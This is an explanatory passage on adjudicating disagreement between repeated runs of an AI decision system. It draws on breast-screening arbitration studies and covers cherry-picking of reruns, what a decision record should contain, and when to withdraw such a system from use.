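Arbitration mainly prevents unnecessary recalls. Diagnostic Imaging reports on a study of 805,206 women in which at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration reduced this to 4.08%, below the 4.76% whom the first reader alone would have recalled. The second reader was still useful, since 627 of the 7,055 cancers were found only by the second reader.

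But arbitrators dismiss some real cancers. In *Discrepant screening mammography assessments*, a third radiologist reviewed past disagreements from a set of 84,927 mammograms. When the two original readers had not seen each other's decisions, arbitration would have lowered the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2% and the share of cancers the programme caught from 83.2% to 76.0%.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in more detail. The study used past mammograms from two London centres and followed the women's records for 39 months. One arm used the two original readers' decisions, and the other replaced the second reader with an AI tool from Google. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated 8,732 cases. In the table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

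| Women recalled | Two people: before | After | Person and AI: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |
| Cancer found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancer found between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

With two human readers, arbitration spared about 2,300 women an unnecessary recall. It also cancelled the recall of about 56 women who had cancer or developed it later, including 26 whose cancer the real programme had found at that screening. The AI tool flagged many cancers that doctors found only later, but most of the potential for earlier detection was lost because the arbitrators rejected most of these warnings.

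The arbitrators had good reasons to be sceptical. When the tool recommended recalling a woman without cancer, they overruled it in 2,307 of 3,124 cases (74%). They wrongly overruled it in 93 cases where the woman had cancer. Specialists knew the cancer's location in 84 of these, and the tool had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84. In those 36 cases, the tool was right to recommend recall but gave the arbitrators no sound reason to agree.

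These results come from rereading old images, and the arbitrators' decisions did not affect patients. Arbitration in screening still offers lessons for adjudicating between runs. One is to keep the first judgements separate. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that second readers who can see the first reader's decision tend to copy recalls, so doubtful cases never reach arbitration. Another lesson is that adjudication is a distinct skill. *Arbitration guidance*, written for directors of UK screening services, explains that arbitrators need different abilities from ordinary readers and develop them through experience and feedback on past cases.

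An adjudicator who sees only the cases where the runs disagree can't catch mistakes that every run made, just as an arbitrator who sees only the disagreements between two readers can't catch a cancer that both missed.

Adding a reader who often disagrees moves work to the adjudicator. In Warren and colleagues' study, the AI tool halved the number of initial human readings, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. The researchers estimated that total reading time would still fall by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

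### Rerunning until the preferred answer appears

An adjudicator who dislikes the result can always ask for another run. If a system recommends an option in only 10% of runs, there is a 90% chance that it will recommend that option at least once in 22 runs. An adjudicator who reports only the last run can therefore make an unlikely recommendation look like the system's normal answer.

This can happen without intent to deceive. People tend to look harder for faults in results they find surprising, and each fault is a reason to run the system again. Rewording the prompt or adjusting the weights in a score until the favoured option wins has the same effect.

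Further runs are legitimate if the reason for them doesn't depend on which option is ahead. A team may repeat a run if its log records a fault, or continue a search if its score is still improving. If the team needs more runs to estimate how often the recommendations differ, it should decide how many before starting and report the new runs together with the old ones. An adjudicator who disagrees with the system can overrule it and explain why, which is more honest than rerunning it until it produces the answer they want.

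### What the record should contain

The record should let another person reconstruct the decision and challenge it. For each case where the runs diverged, it needs:

- the question, the inputs and the log of every run, including discarded runs and the reason for discarding them;
- the number of runs behind each recommendation, and any scores with their uncertainty;
- the cause that the team identified and the test that supported it;
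- the adjudicator's view before seeing the runs, the final decision and the reasons for it;
- the name of the person responsible, and what new fact would reopen the decision.

The reasons for a decision matter more than they may seem to when the case is fresh. Warren and colleagues discovered that the AI tool had often marked the wrong place, which was possible only because the study had kept the marked locations as well as the yes-or-no decisions. For the clinics, the record should state that D and E were nearly tied and that the agency chose E for its bus station and lease. If the bus station closes before building starts, the agency will know to look at D again.

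When a decision concerns a person, the record should also show whether equally valid runs would have led to a different outcome. Without that information, the person can't make an informed appeal.

An organisation can also use these records to check the adjudicators, by giving a sample of divided cases to a second adjudicator who doesn't know the first one's decision. If the two often disagree, the organisation has replaced variation between runs with variation between people, and it needs clearer criteria or better evidence.

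### When to take the system out of use

Disagreement between runs is not enough reason to abandon a system. Mammogram readers regularly disagree, and screening programmes keep using them because arbitration resolves the disagreements well enough. The warning signs are rising disagreement, disagreement whose cause nobody can find or fix, and a review process that costs more than the system saves.

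The local authority with the hardship grants can set triggers for each. In its calibration cases, the runs were divided on 45% of applications. If they are divided on 60 of the next 100, chance alone would produce a figure that high less than 1% of the time. The authority should then stop accepting unanimous recommendations automatically, send every application to staff, and look for a change in the model or the applicants. It can resume automatic acceptance once it has found the cause and repeated the calibration.

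The cost trigger follows from the earlier figures. A review costs £50, while accepting a unanimous recommendation costs an average of £25 (5% of £500). The authority saves an average of £25 each time it accepts a unanimous recommendation without review. If each run costs £1, ten runs on each of 400 applications cost £4,000, so at least 160 applications (40%) must be unanimous for the system to pay for itself. If fewer are unanimous, it would cost less to have staff decide every application without the system.

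The authority should stop using the system immediately, whatever the savings, if spot checks find too many errors among the unanimous recommendations, or if the runs keep diverging on the same kind of applicant and staff can't explain why. It should also reopen past decisions that the same fault may have affected, starting with the refusals, since those applicants may still be going without money they were entitled to.
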